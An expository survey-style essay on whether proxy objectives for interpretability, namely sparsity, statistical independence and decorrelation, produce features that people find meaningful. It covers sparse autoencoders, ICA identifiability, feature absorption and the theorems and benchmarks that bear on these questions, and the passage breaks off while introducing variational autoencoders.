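# Do sparsity, independence and decorrelation produce meaningful features? Testing interpretability proxies against semantic measures

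## Proxy objectives and the measures of meaning they stand for

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms people can follow. For each input, every layer of a network such as a language model produces a long list of numbers, called its *activation*. Researchers search these activations for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and hope that each feature will match something a person could name, such as a language, a legal term or a closing bracket.

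Nobody has a list of a network's true features. In *SAEBench*, a test suite for one popular feature-finding method, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give this lack of labels as the reason researchers optimise properties that a computer can calculate without them. A property that stands in for interpretability in this way is a *proxy objective*. The usual ones are sparsity, statistical independence, decorrelation and accurate reconstruction. None of their formulas contains a term for meaning, so whether features that score well on them also make sense to people is an empirical question. Answering it takes a separate *semantic measure*, which uses human judgment, labelled data or an intervention in the network to test whether a feature corresponds to a concept.

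### Features, neurons and superposition

"Feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network had discovered and chemists had not. They tentatively settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. If features need not be understandable to people, a network may have real features that nobody can name, and a method that recovered them exactly would still do badly on a semantic measure.

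Most methods assume that a feature is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in the activation. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. If several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where each w is the direction of one feature. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all concepts are) and treats only the weak version as tenable across models.

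The obvious candidates for these directions are the axes themselves, which are the individual neurons. Some neurons are *monosemantic*, meaning that they respond to only one recognisable concept, but many are *polysemantic* and respond to several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

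Polysemantic neurons can arise because features don't align with the axes. In some layers, nothing in the architecture singles out particular axes. One could apply an invertible linear map to the activations of such a layer, undo it in the next layer's weights, and have a network with identical behaviour and completely different axes. A second possible cause, which has shaped most recent work, is *superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions, so the features cannot each have their own neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, but rightly distinguishes superposition, which concerns how many features a layer holds, from polysemanticity, which concerns what one neuron responds to.

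*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates overlapping storage with three colours in a two-dimensional space. The directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart. Pure red at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and setting negative values to zero removes these false readings. When red and green are both present at strength 1, each gives a reading of only 0.5. All three at equal strength cancel out, leaving an activation of zero. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once.

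A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network represents features along these almost perpendicular directions, so each active feature looks like a faint activation of many others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and they argue that a network can tolerate it if its features are rare enough. Superposition makes the features harder to list, because classical techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives this limit as a key reason why the field moved to methods that can return more.

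### Decorrelation, independence and sparsity

Suppose a method rewrites each activation as a new list of numbers, z₁ to zₙ. Each proxy is a condition on how these numbers are distributed across many inputs.

*Decorrelation* requires every pair of dimensions to have zero covariance: Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j. The covariance matrix, the table of all pairwise covariances, is then diagonal. Principal component analysis achieves this by rotating the data. A network can also learn it: *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) sets out the loss of a method named Barlow Twins, which compares the network's outputs for two altered versions of each input. If C is the table of correlations between the two sets of outputs, the loss is

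Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

The left-hand sum keeps each dimension stable under the alteration, and the right-hand sum pushes correlations between different dimensions towards zero. This may make the dimensions more meaningful, because if no dimension repeats another, each may represent something distinct. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) traces this reasoning to Horace Barlow's 1961 principle that a perceptual code should not be redundant.

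*Independence* requires the joint distribution to be the product of the separate ones: P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ). Knowing one dimension then gives no information about the rest. Independence is much stricter than decorrelation, which only requires zero covariance between dimensions. For example, if z₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and z₂ is its square, their covariance is zero even though z₁ determines z₂.

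The standard method for seeking independence is independent component analysis (ICA). Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, introduces it with the cocktail-party problem, in which two microphones record different mixtures of the same voice and music, and the task is to recover the two sources. ICA assumes that the recordings x are a linear mixture of independent sources s, so that x = As for some unknown matrix A. It centres the data, removes the correlations and rescales every direction to equal variance, then looks for a rotation that makes the dimensions as independent as possible. One way to score a rotation is the multi-information, the sum of the entropies of the separate dimensions minus their joint entropy, which is zero only when the dimensions are independent. Whether the best rotation recovers the real sources depends on how those sources are distributed.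 *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) gives the usual reason for linking independence to meaning, which is that if independent factors generated the data, such as the orientation of an object and the lighting on it, then independent dimensions might capture one factor each.

*Sparsity* requires only a few dimensions to be active for any one input. L0 counts the non-zero values, while L1 adds up their absolute sizes, |z₁| + … + |zₙ|. L0 is what people usually mean by sparsity, but it changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for a training algorithm to follow. L1 does have a slope, so training commonly uses it as a proxy for L0, which is itself a proxy for meaning. The two measures can rank lists differently. The list (3, 0, 0, 0) has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 3, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 2.

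The expectation that sparsity yields meaning rests on the assumption that only a small fraction of all possible factors is relevant to any given observation, which *Representation Learning* (2012) states as a prior about the world. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, add that a person could not use an explanation with a thousand active units, even if every unit had a clear meaning. This is a good argument for short explanations, but it gives no reason to expect that the few remaining units will be meaningful.

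These proxies can also conflict. Features for French and German are both sparse, but they are dependent because a passage in one language is seldom also in the other. If each language occurs in a tenth of all passages and the two never occur together, their indicators have a covariance of −0.01. A method that requires decorrelated dimensions cannot return these two indicators unchanged, even if a human reader finds them natural.

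### The sparse autoencoder

Current claims about sparsity are most often based on the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a larger network's activations from a wide set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called *latents* rather than features because the SAE learns them, and they may not match the features that the larger network represents.

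An SAE encodes an activation x and then reconstructs it. For each latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative: h = ReLU(Wx + b), where h is the list of latent values and ReLU is the cut-off at zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction dᵢ in activation space and adds the results to a constant vector c, giving the reconstruction x̂ = c + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …. There are normally more latents than dimensions, so the method can in principle list features held in superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses activations of 512 numbers from the small model Pythia-70M, so a dictionary twice that width has 1,024 latents.

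Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 sum of the latent values, and the weight λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE trades for sparsity. The penalty keeps the number of active latents down, and the reconstruction term prevents the SAE from minimizing the loss by switching every latent off. Doubling the length of a direction dᵢ and halving the value hᵢ would halve that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Cunningham and colleagues hold every direction at a fixed length.

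Later designs impose sparsity differently. TopK, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) defines it, keeps only the k largest latent values for each input. BatchTopK applies such a limit across a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and sets values below it to zero. Matryoshka SAEs change the loss so that nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own.

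Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. One common score is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that x̂ captures. Another is loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts the next word when x̂ replaces x, on a scale where deleting the activation scores 0 and leaving it unchanged scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues argue against relying on this comparison with a thought experiment about an SAE of unlimited width in which exactly one latent fires for each input. Such an SAE could be a lookup table, with a separate latent for every activation and a copy of that activation as the latent's direction. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, the lowest value at which reconstructions can vary with the input.

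### Measures of meaning

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) separates structural metrics, such as reconstruction error, from functional ones, and notes that structural metrics do not directly test whether a latent corresponds to a concept. Four kinds of measure are meant to test this directly.

The most direct way to measure meaning is to ask people. A researcher can show a judge the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly and ask what they have in common. The researcher can also use an intrusion test, a method from research on topic models, by adding one unrelated item to a set that supposedly belongs together and asking the judge to pick it out. If people cannot find the intruder, the set has no theme that they can see.

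Human judges are slow and an SAE may have many thousands of latents, so a language model is often used instead. The model writes a description of a latent, then uses that description to predict where the latent fires on other text.

Both of these start with a latent and look for a concept, whereas measures of agreement with labelled concepts start with a concept and look for latents. In *sparse probing*, a researcher takes texts labelled for a concept, such as positive or negative sentiment, finds the k latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, and fits a simple classifier to those latents alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept well. The method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can only test an SAE for concepts that someone has labelled.

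A latent can fire reliably on a concept without affecting how the network uses that concept. Interventions test for an effect by changing the latent and observing the output. RAVEL, a test in Karvonen and colleagues' suite, transfers latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The aim is for the model to place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. One part of the score measures whether the intended fact changed, and another measures whether related facts stayed the same.

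Whichever measure researchers use, they also have to decide how to combine the scores for individual latents into a score for the whole SAE. Zhang and Wang point out that monosemanticity is a property of a single latent, so a dictionary of monosemantic latents may still contain duplicates or miss half the concepts. They also object to the unweighted average over latents that most evaluations use. A few latents can account for much of the total activation, and a misleading description of one of these distorts an explanation far more than a misleading description of a latent that rarely fires.

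### When a proxy counts as valid

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify evaluations by how closely they match real use. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their actual work with the system, such as diagnosing patients. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal proxy, such as sparsity. They consider a proxy acceptable only if it has already been shown, with people, to be appropriate. They leave open the problem of which proxies suit which tasks.

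That condition also applies to a language-model judge and a classifier on labelled text. Neither involves a person at the moment of scoring, so both are functionally grounded under the same classification. Researchers have to check them against human judgment before using them to validate sparsity or independence.

A valid proxy must at least rise when the semantic measure rises, and the range over which it does so matters. A proxy might correctly rank SAEs above principal component analysis but be useless for choosing between two values of λ, a choice researchers routinely use it to make.

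A proxy must also distinguish trained systems from random ones, and so must a semantic measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, builds controls by randomising the weights of a trained SAE or shuffling its decoder directions among the latents, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at its random starting values. If such a control scores as well as a fully trained SAE, the score does not depend on what the randomised, shuffled or frozen part learns in training.

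Chanin also argues that any score of SAE quality should track the ground truth on synthetic data where it is known, and should not fall as training proceeds. The score should vary little between random seeds, differ between SAEs by more than its noise, and rank SAEs the same way under settings that ought to be interchangeable. Chanin notes that stability alone proves little, since an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents could be stable and distinguish between SAEs while measuring nothing of interest.

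The hardest requirement is that a proxy still track meaning after it has been optimised. Take the concepts "mammal" and "pig", with perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE would naturally represent a pig with both latents at strength 1, giving an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. But it can fold the mammal direction into the pig latent and stop the mammal latent from firing on pigs. The reconstruction is identical, while L0 drops to 1 and L1 to about 1.41, so the loss improves even though the latent that looked like "mammal" now stands for "mammal, except pigs". Researchers call this *feature absorption*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites it among the signs that sparsity stops tracking interpretability under enough optimisation pressure, and adds that perhaps no proxy will be sufficient. A correlation between proxy and meaning across SAEs can rule out this failure only if some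 of those SAEs were strongly optimised for the proxy.

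## What the mathematics of each objective can and cannot guarantee

A proof can settle part of the question before anyone trains a network. Suppose a few underlying quantities, called *sources*, generated the data. The representation with the best proxy score may or may not consist of those sources, depending on their distribution, as an example with two sources shows.

### One rotation under each objective

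Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. To have something to name, say that s₁ is +1 for a French sentence and −1 for an English one, while s₂ is +1 for a question and −1 for a statement. On a plot of s₁ against s₂, the four combinations form the corners of a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

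A French question has u = 1.41 and v = 0, while an English question has u = 0 and v = 1.41. Each new coordinate mixes language with sentence type, so a person looking for nameable features would prefer the original pair.

Reconstruction error can't distinguish the two pairs, because both determine the data exactly. Decorrelation can't either. The original coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0, and so do u and v. The covariance of u and v is the average of uv, which is half the average of s₂² − s₁², or zero. The same is true at every other angle, because a rotation R turns the identity covariance matrix I into RIRᵀ, which is again I.

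Independence does distinguish the original pair from the rotated pair. If u is 1.41, v must be 0, so u and v are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. The multi-information is 0 bits for the original pair and 1 bit for the rotated pair, where u and v have 1.5 bits of entropy each but only 2 bits jointly.

Sparsity also distinguishes the true axes from the rotated ones, but it ranks the rotated ones higher. Every input has an L1 of 2 on the true axes and 1.41 on axes rotated by 45 degrees, and L0 falls from 2 to 1. For a rotation by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, L1 is 2cos θ, which falls steadily as θ grows. The true axes therefore have the highest L1 of any rotation, and a training algorithm that minimized L1 would move away from them even if it started nearby.

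The result reverses if the sources are usually 0. Suppose each source is 0 nine times in ten and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. Most non-zero inputs then have a single active source, which the rotated axes spread over two coordinates.

| Sources and axes | Covariance matrix | Multi-information | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ±1, original axes | I | 0 bits | 2 | 2 |
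| Always ±1, rotated axes | I | 1 bit | 1 | 1.41 |
| Usually 0, original axes | 0.1 × I | 0 bits | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Usually 0, rotated axes | 0.1 × I | 0.68 bits | 0.37 | 0.27 |

If each source is non-zero with probability p, the average L1 is 2p on the original axes and √2(2p − p²) on the rotated ones, so the original axes have the lower L1 when p is below about 0.59. For L0 the threshold is 0.67, so at p = 0.6 L1 is lower on the rotated axes but L0 is lower on the original ones. Minimising L1 therefore recovers the sources when they are sparse enough and mixes them together otherwise, and you can't tell from a low L1 score which has happened.

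### Decorrelation as a proxy for monosemantic neurons

Because decorrelation ignores rotation, it is a risky measure of what single neurons mean. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, nevertheless use it as a proxy for monosemanticity in language models. They work with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely, and add this term to its loss:

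‖zzᵀ − I‖².

Here z holds normalised activations, and the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The term is zero when every off-diagonal similarity is zero.

The derivation starts from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which a matrix W turns features X into activations Z = WX. If the columns of W don't overlap, WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D, and Yan and colleagues treat this as the monosemantic case. They also assume that XᵀX = I and conclude

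ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D.

This last step fails in general. One counterexample is D = diag(1, 2) with X the 45-degree rotation whose rows are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Here XᵀX = I, but XᵀDX is not diagonal, because its rows are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The step would be valid if all columns of W had the same length, because D would then be a multiple of I.

Even with that correction, the argument shows only that monosemantic neurons have decorrelated activations. A proxy needs the converse, that neurons with decorrelated activations are monosemantic, which is false. If W is itself the 45-degree rotation, WᵀW is the identity and the activations pass the test, yet each of the two neurons responds equally strongly to both features. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic, even though the features have perpendicular directions and so are not in superposition.

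Another problem is that ZᵀZ compares inputs rather than neurons if each column of X is one input. Similarities between neurons would come from ZZᵀ. The score that Yan and colleagues report is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations of different inputs, on 1,000 sampled texts. Rotating the activation space leaves these cosines unchanged, so a layer with one concept per neuron would get the same score as a rotated copy in which every neuron mixes many concepts.

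The experiments don't fill this gap. As validation, the paper notes that preference training changes the score in Llama models much as it changes another monosemanticity proxy, computed from weights and biases, in GPT-2 models. This compares two proxies across different model families. The regulariser also increased the variance across activation dimensions in deeper layers, which the paper interprets as sparsity, although doubling every activation would quadruple that variance without making the activations any sparser. The lists of top tokens are more suggestive. After training on a toxicity dataset, prominent dimensions in the last layer of a Llama 2 model corresponded to words such as "killed", "attacked" and "injured", while those in early layers corresponded to fragments. But these lists compare layers within a model, so they can't show what the regulariser changed.

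The clearest gain was in behaviour. On the toxicity task, the share of outputs that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable rose from 44% to 56% for the 7-billion-parameter base Llama 2 model. That is a good reason to use the regulariser for preference training, but it provides little evidence about the neurons. None of the evidence comes from people rating what individual neurons respond to.

### What independence determines

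ICA chooses a rotation using information that decorrelation ignores. Rotating whitened data doesn't change its covariance, so ICA relies on higher moments, such as skewness (the asymmetry of a distribution) and kurtosis (the weight of its tails), as Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira explain in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023).

The search looks for directions along which the data's distribution is as far as possible from Gaussian (normal). By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture usually looks more Gaussian than its sources. This happens even with two sources. In the example with values of ±1, the average fourth power is 1 for the source s₁ and 2 for the mixture u, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable with the same variance.

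Suppose x = As, where A is an invertible matrix, the sources s are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. Then, by the identifiability theorem for linear ICA, any linear transformation of x that makes its dimensions independent recovers the sources, up to their order and scale. Order and scale cannot be determined from the data, because x stays the same if the sources and the columns of A are reordered together, or if a source is doubled and its column is halved.

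Gaussian sources are an exception. If two independent Gaussian sources have equal variance, their joint density is rotationally symmetric. The coordinates remain independent after any rotation, so independence cannot identify which axes generated the data.

Two other conditions limit how far the theorem applies to neural networks. It requires A to be invertible, which allows no more sources than dimensions, so linear ICA can't separate three colour features stored in a plane. It also requires independent sources, and features of real text are seldom independent, as the earlier case of French and German showed. An algorithm will still return the rotation whose components are as independent as possible, but the theorem guarantees nothing about those components when no independent sources exist.

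The method can work well in practice despite this. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to word vectors from seven languages, and the resulting axes corresponded across languages much more closely than principal components did. For example, the vector for "ferrari" had large values on two axes, one where "cars" had the highest value and another where "italian" did. These words are evidence about meaning because a person can interpret them, but axes whose top words had no recognizable theme could also have met the independence objective.

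Independence no longer identifies the original variables if the transformation can be nonlinear. Let t = s₁s₂, where s₁ is again language and s₂ is sentence type. Then t is +1 for French questions and English statements, and −1 for English questions and French statements. The variables s₁ and t are independent, each takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, and together they determine s₂. The pair (s₁, t) has the same joint distribution as (s₁, s₂), so it has the same covariance, multi-information, L0 and L1. Linear ICA avoids this ambiguity only because no linear map turns s₁ and s₂ into t.

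Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed how general the problem is in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). Any two continuous variables x₁ and x₂, however strongly they depend on each other, can be made independent by replacing x₁ with its percentile and x₂ with its percentile among cases with the same x₁. In the cocktail-party problem, the first "independent component" found this way would be the first microphone's recording on a new scale, with voice and music still mixed together.

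Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a similar impossibility theorem for representation learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor into every new dimension without changing the joint distribution.

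One such transformation converts each factor to a Gaussian variable with the same percentiles, rotates the result by 45 degrees, and converts the new coordinates back. If the lighting in an image is at its 90th percentile and the orientation of the object at its 50th, the new dimensions are at about their 82nd and 18th percentiles. Each new dimension depends on both lighting and orientation, yet the two are independent and have the same distributions as the original factors.

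A network that generates images from lighting and orientation could generate the same images from the mixed dimensions by first undoing the transformation. Unlabelled images therefore cannot show which pair is the real one, however many there are. Locatello and colleagues also tested this with data whose factors they knew, but the theorem already establishes that identifying the real factors requires combining independence with labels, knowledge of how the factors vary, or limits on the functions a model may use.

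### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A sparse dictionary can hold more directions than linear ICA, but this leaves more for the objective to determine. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between different latent explanations of the same data.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) gives an early example of this in small networks trained to recover 512 known features from 64 numbers. Networks with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one, 503 of the 512 features each had a dedicated neuron, while others were mostly polysemantic. The loss measured how well the networks recovered the features, and it could not distinguish between the two kinds of solution.

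Ambiguity can arise even when the directions are known. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (1, 1) can then be written as either the first two directions at strength 1 or the diagonal direction at strength √2. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, any SAE that uses all the directions has this kind of ambiguity. A second encoder can match the original's reconstruction accuracy while activating different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs.

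The usual remedy is a condition called the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, where D is now the dictionary and δ is a small number. In words, the dictionary may not stretch or shrink a sparse code by much. If two codes with k active latents each gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and D would map it to zero. The inequality rules this out if it covers codes with up to 2k entries. The condition concerns overlap between directions, since directions that nearly coincide, or nearly cancel in small groups, violate it.

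Nelson and colleagues impose the condition only on combinations of directions that occur in the data, because checking every possible combination is infeasible. They prove that two training runs then reach nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct accurately and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. They define identifiability as agreement between runs, which they call a "bare minimum" because two conflicting accounts of a network can't both be right.

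Agreement between runs does not guarantee that the answer is right, though. In the example with sources of ±1, every successful search for the rotation with the lowest L1 would return u and v instead of the sources.

Agreement between runs can also change without any visible effect on meaning. Nelson and colleagues compared standard TopK SAEs with a version that allows negative latent values, using activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. With negative values allowed, the overlap between the latents that two runs activated for the same input rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy in sparse probing, which tests latents against labelled concepts, stayed at about 0.91.

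Other theorems do concern the true features of a data model. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified SAE without an L1 penalty and find that it generally fails to recover these features. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation exactly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

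Recovery becomes exact and unique in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap and there is one latent for each feature. Nearly every active input then contains a single feature, so nothing interferes with it. The features must be rare in the data itself, and training an SAE to a lower L0 doesn't make them rarer. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a more optimistic result for a different training method. It proves that an algorithm that adapts the SAE's biases recovers every feature under the paper's own statistical model.

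*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest uniqueness claim. It assumes that a dictionary of M directions describes every activation exactly, with at most K directions active at a time. It also assumes that every combination of K features occurs, with enough variation in strength, and that no small group of directions nearly cancels. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same kind can describe the activations with fewer than K active directions. Any such dictionary with the same M and K must be identical apart from order, and any with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active directions for some input.

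They illustrate the result with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word shortens descriptions of that scene, but to describe a tree in a field, the person has to add a second word meaning "no sidewalk". With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", "tree" alone would be enough.

A second theorem shows that a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, if the number of active latents suits the data. For a dictionary of m latents, the guarantee covers each feature whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features after the m most common. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees twice as many. In simulations, considerably more features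 were recoverable than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues say that uniqueness doesn't prove that such features exist, so they tested predictions of the theory on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These figures are good evidence that sparse dictionaries capture something stable in the activations. They don't show whether the matching directions are features that the network uses, or concepts that a person would recognise.

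These theorems depend heavily on the assumption that no small group of directions is linearly dependent. The assumption excludes a dictionary containing (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, but ordinary SAE training doesn't. An L1 penalty favors adding the diagonal direction, because doing so lowers the penalty on an input that contains both features at strength 1 from 2 to 1.41. This holds even when the two features are independent, as long as the SAE has a spare latent.

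*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) examines this incentive when width is unlimited. The optimal dictionary then gives each ray of data (each distinct direction from the origin) its own latent, which is close to the lookup table that Karvonen and colleagues imagined. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine how finely to divide the data, so the number of latents has to set the limit.

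The same incentive applies to features that vary continuously. For example, a feature's values might lie on a circle of radius 1, covered by evenly spaced latents. If two neighbouring latents exactly reconstruct the point halfway between them, the L1 norm of their activations is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24, so adding latents slightly lowers the L1 penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such circles and found that the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered them. They remark that this solution is not obviously better for interpretability.

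A common feature that an SAE keeps subdividing across many latents could also crowd out other features. In one simulation, a single feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It is unknown whether this happens in real networks. When the toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped subdividing early.

### Why sparsity produces absorption

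The same arithmetic produces feature absorption when one feature implies another. In the earlier example, call the direction for "mammal" p and the direction for "pig" c. Since c never occurs without p, the only active inputs are p and p + c.

Absorption replaces the direction c with the merged direction (p + c)/√2. The SAE then represents p + c with one latent at strength 1.41 instead of two at strength 1, which is why L1 fell from 2 to 1.41. Both versions of the SAE have two latents, and an input with p alone has an L1 of 1 in both. If c occurs in a fraction q of all inputs, the merged version reduces the average loss by 0.59λq, where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty.

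If a tenth of all texts mention mammals and a hundredth mention pigs, the "mammal" latent now misses one mammal text in ten. Once every species has its own merged latent, the general latent is no longer needed and can disappear. Researchers call this wider pattern *feature splitting*. Dorrell cites a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Larger SAEs replaced it with separate latents for its digits, its letters and text in the ASCII character set.

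An SAE doesn't have to jump from one solution to the other. For any t between 0 and 1,

p + c = (1 − t)p + (c + tp).

The direction c + tp has length √(1 + t²), so after rescaling it to length 1, the L1 is 1 − t + √(1 + t²). This equals 2 at t = 0, 1.62 at t = 0.5 and 1.41 at t = 1. Because the L1 decreases steadily as t goes from 0 to 1, training that starts with the two correct latents can move gradually into absorption.

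Dorrell proves more generally that in an SAE at an optimum of the L1 loss, no latent turns on only when another latent is on. The proof does not depend on how the data arose, so it applies more broadly than most theorems in this area. If an SAE has no latent for a general feature, that is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes related work that also traces absorption to the training objective, but cautions that such results apply to specified models and don't show that every trained dictionary must fail in this way.

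The one-way implication is essential. If c could also occur alone, an SAE with only p and the merged direction would have to code it as 1.41 times the merged direction minus p, which is impossible because latent values can't be negative. Theorems that guarantee recovery tend to exclude implication. Cui and colleagues assume that all features are independent. Nelson and colleagues require that, for every feature, two inputs can share that feature and no other, but two inputs about pigs always share "mammal" as well. This exclusion is serious because such implications are very common in language. For example, every mention of Paris is a mention of a city.

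Peng and colleagues' third theorem does include hierarchies, and its conclusion is more hopeful. For families with one general feature and two specific ones, they show that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire with each member of a sufficiently common family. This removes the ambiguity in the firing patterns, though the directions remain ambiguous.

This seems to contradict Dorrell's result, but the assumptions differ in two ways. First, the third theorem allows a specific feature to be stronger than its general one. Subtracting a fixed share of the specific feature's strength from the general latent could then make that latent negative, which blocks the slide described above. Second, the theorem caps the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty, so an SAE gains nothing from using fewer latents than the cap allows. The cap may matter in practice, because in some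 of their experiments a latent for a general feature became less accurate as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. Others have measured absorption in language models using labelled concepts, and the theory suggests that the amount of absorption should depend on how tight the sparsity limit is.

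### Recovered sources and meaningful ones

Even when all its conditions hold, a theorem guarantees only that the sources of an assumed data model can be recovered. The example of language and sentence type shows why those sources need not mean anything to people.

Suppose that one network stores s₁ and s₂ along two directions, and another stores s₁ and t, where t is +1 for French questions and English statements. Linear ICA correctly recovers t from the second network, because t is one of that network's features. A person who reads the sentences with t = +1 may still see nothing they have in common. Reconstruction error, covariance, multi-information, L0 and L1 are the same for both networks, so telling them apart requires a human reader or a set of sentences labelled as questions and statements.

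## Experiments on data whose true features are known

A theorem about an objective describes its best solution, but training may reach a different one. Researchers who generate the data themselves can check what training found by comparing the learned features with the true ones. They have mostly tested independence on computer-generated images and sparsity on artificial activations built to resemble those inside a language model.

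### Independent latents for generated images

The dSprites data set contains 737,280 small black-and-white images that differ only in the shape, size, orientation and position of one object. These properties are the *factors* of the data. A representation is *disentangled* if each factor has its own latent, so that enlarging the object changes only one latent.

The usual method is the variational autoencoder (VAE). For every image, its encoder gives each latent a mean μ and a variance σ². Training draws a random value from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the values drawn. The loss is the reconstruction error plus this penalty for each latent:

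½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The penalty is zero only if μ = 0 and σ² = 1. A latent with these values for every image would be pure noise and would give the decoder no information about the image. The penalty therefore pushes the latents towards independent noise, while the reconstruction error favours latents that carry information.

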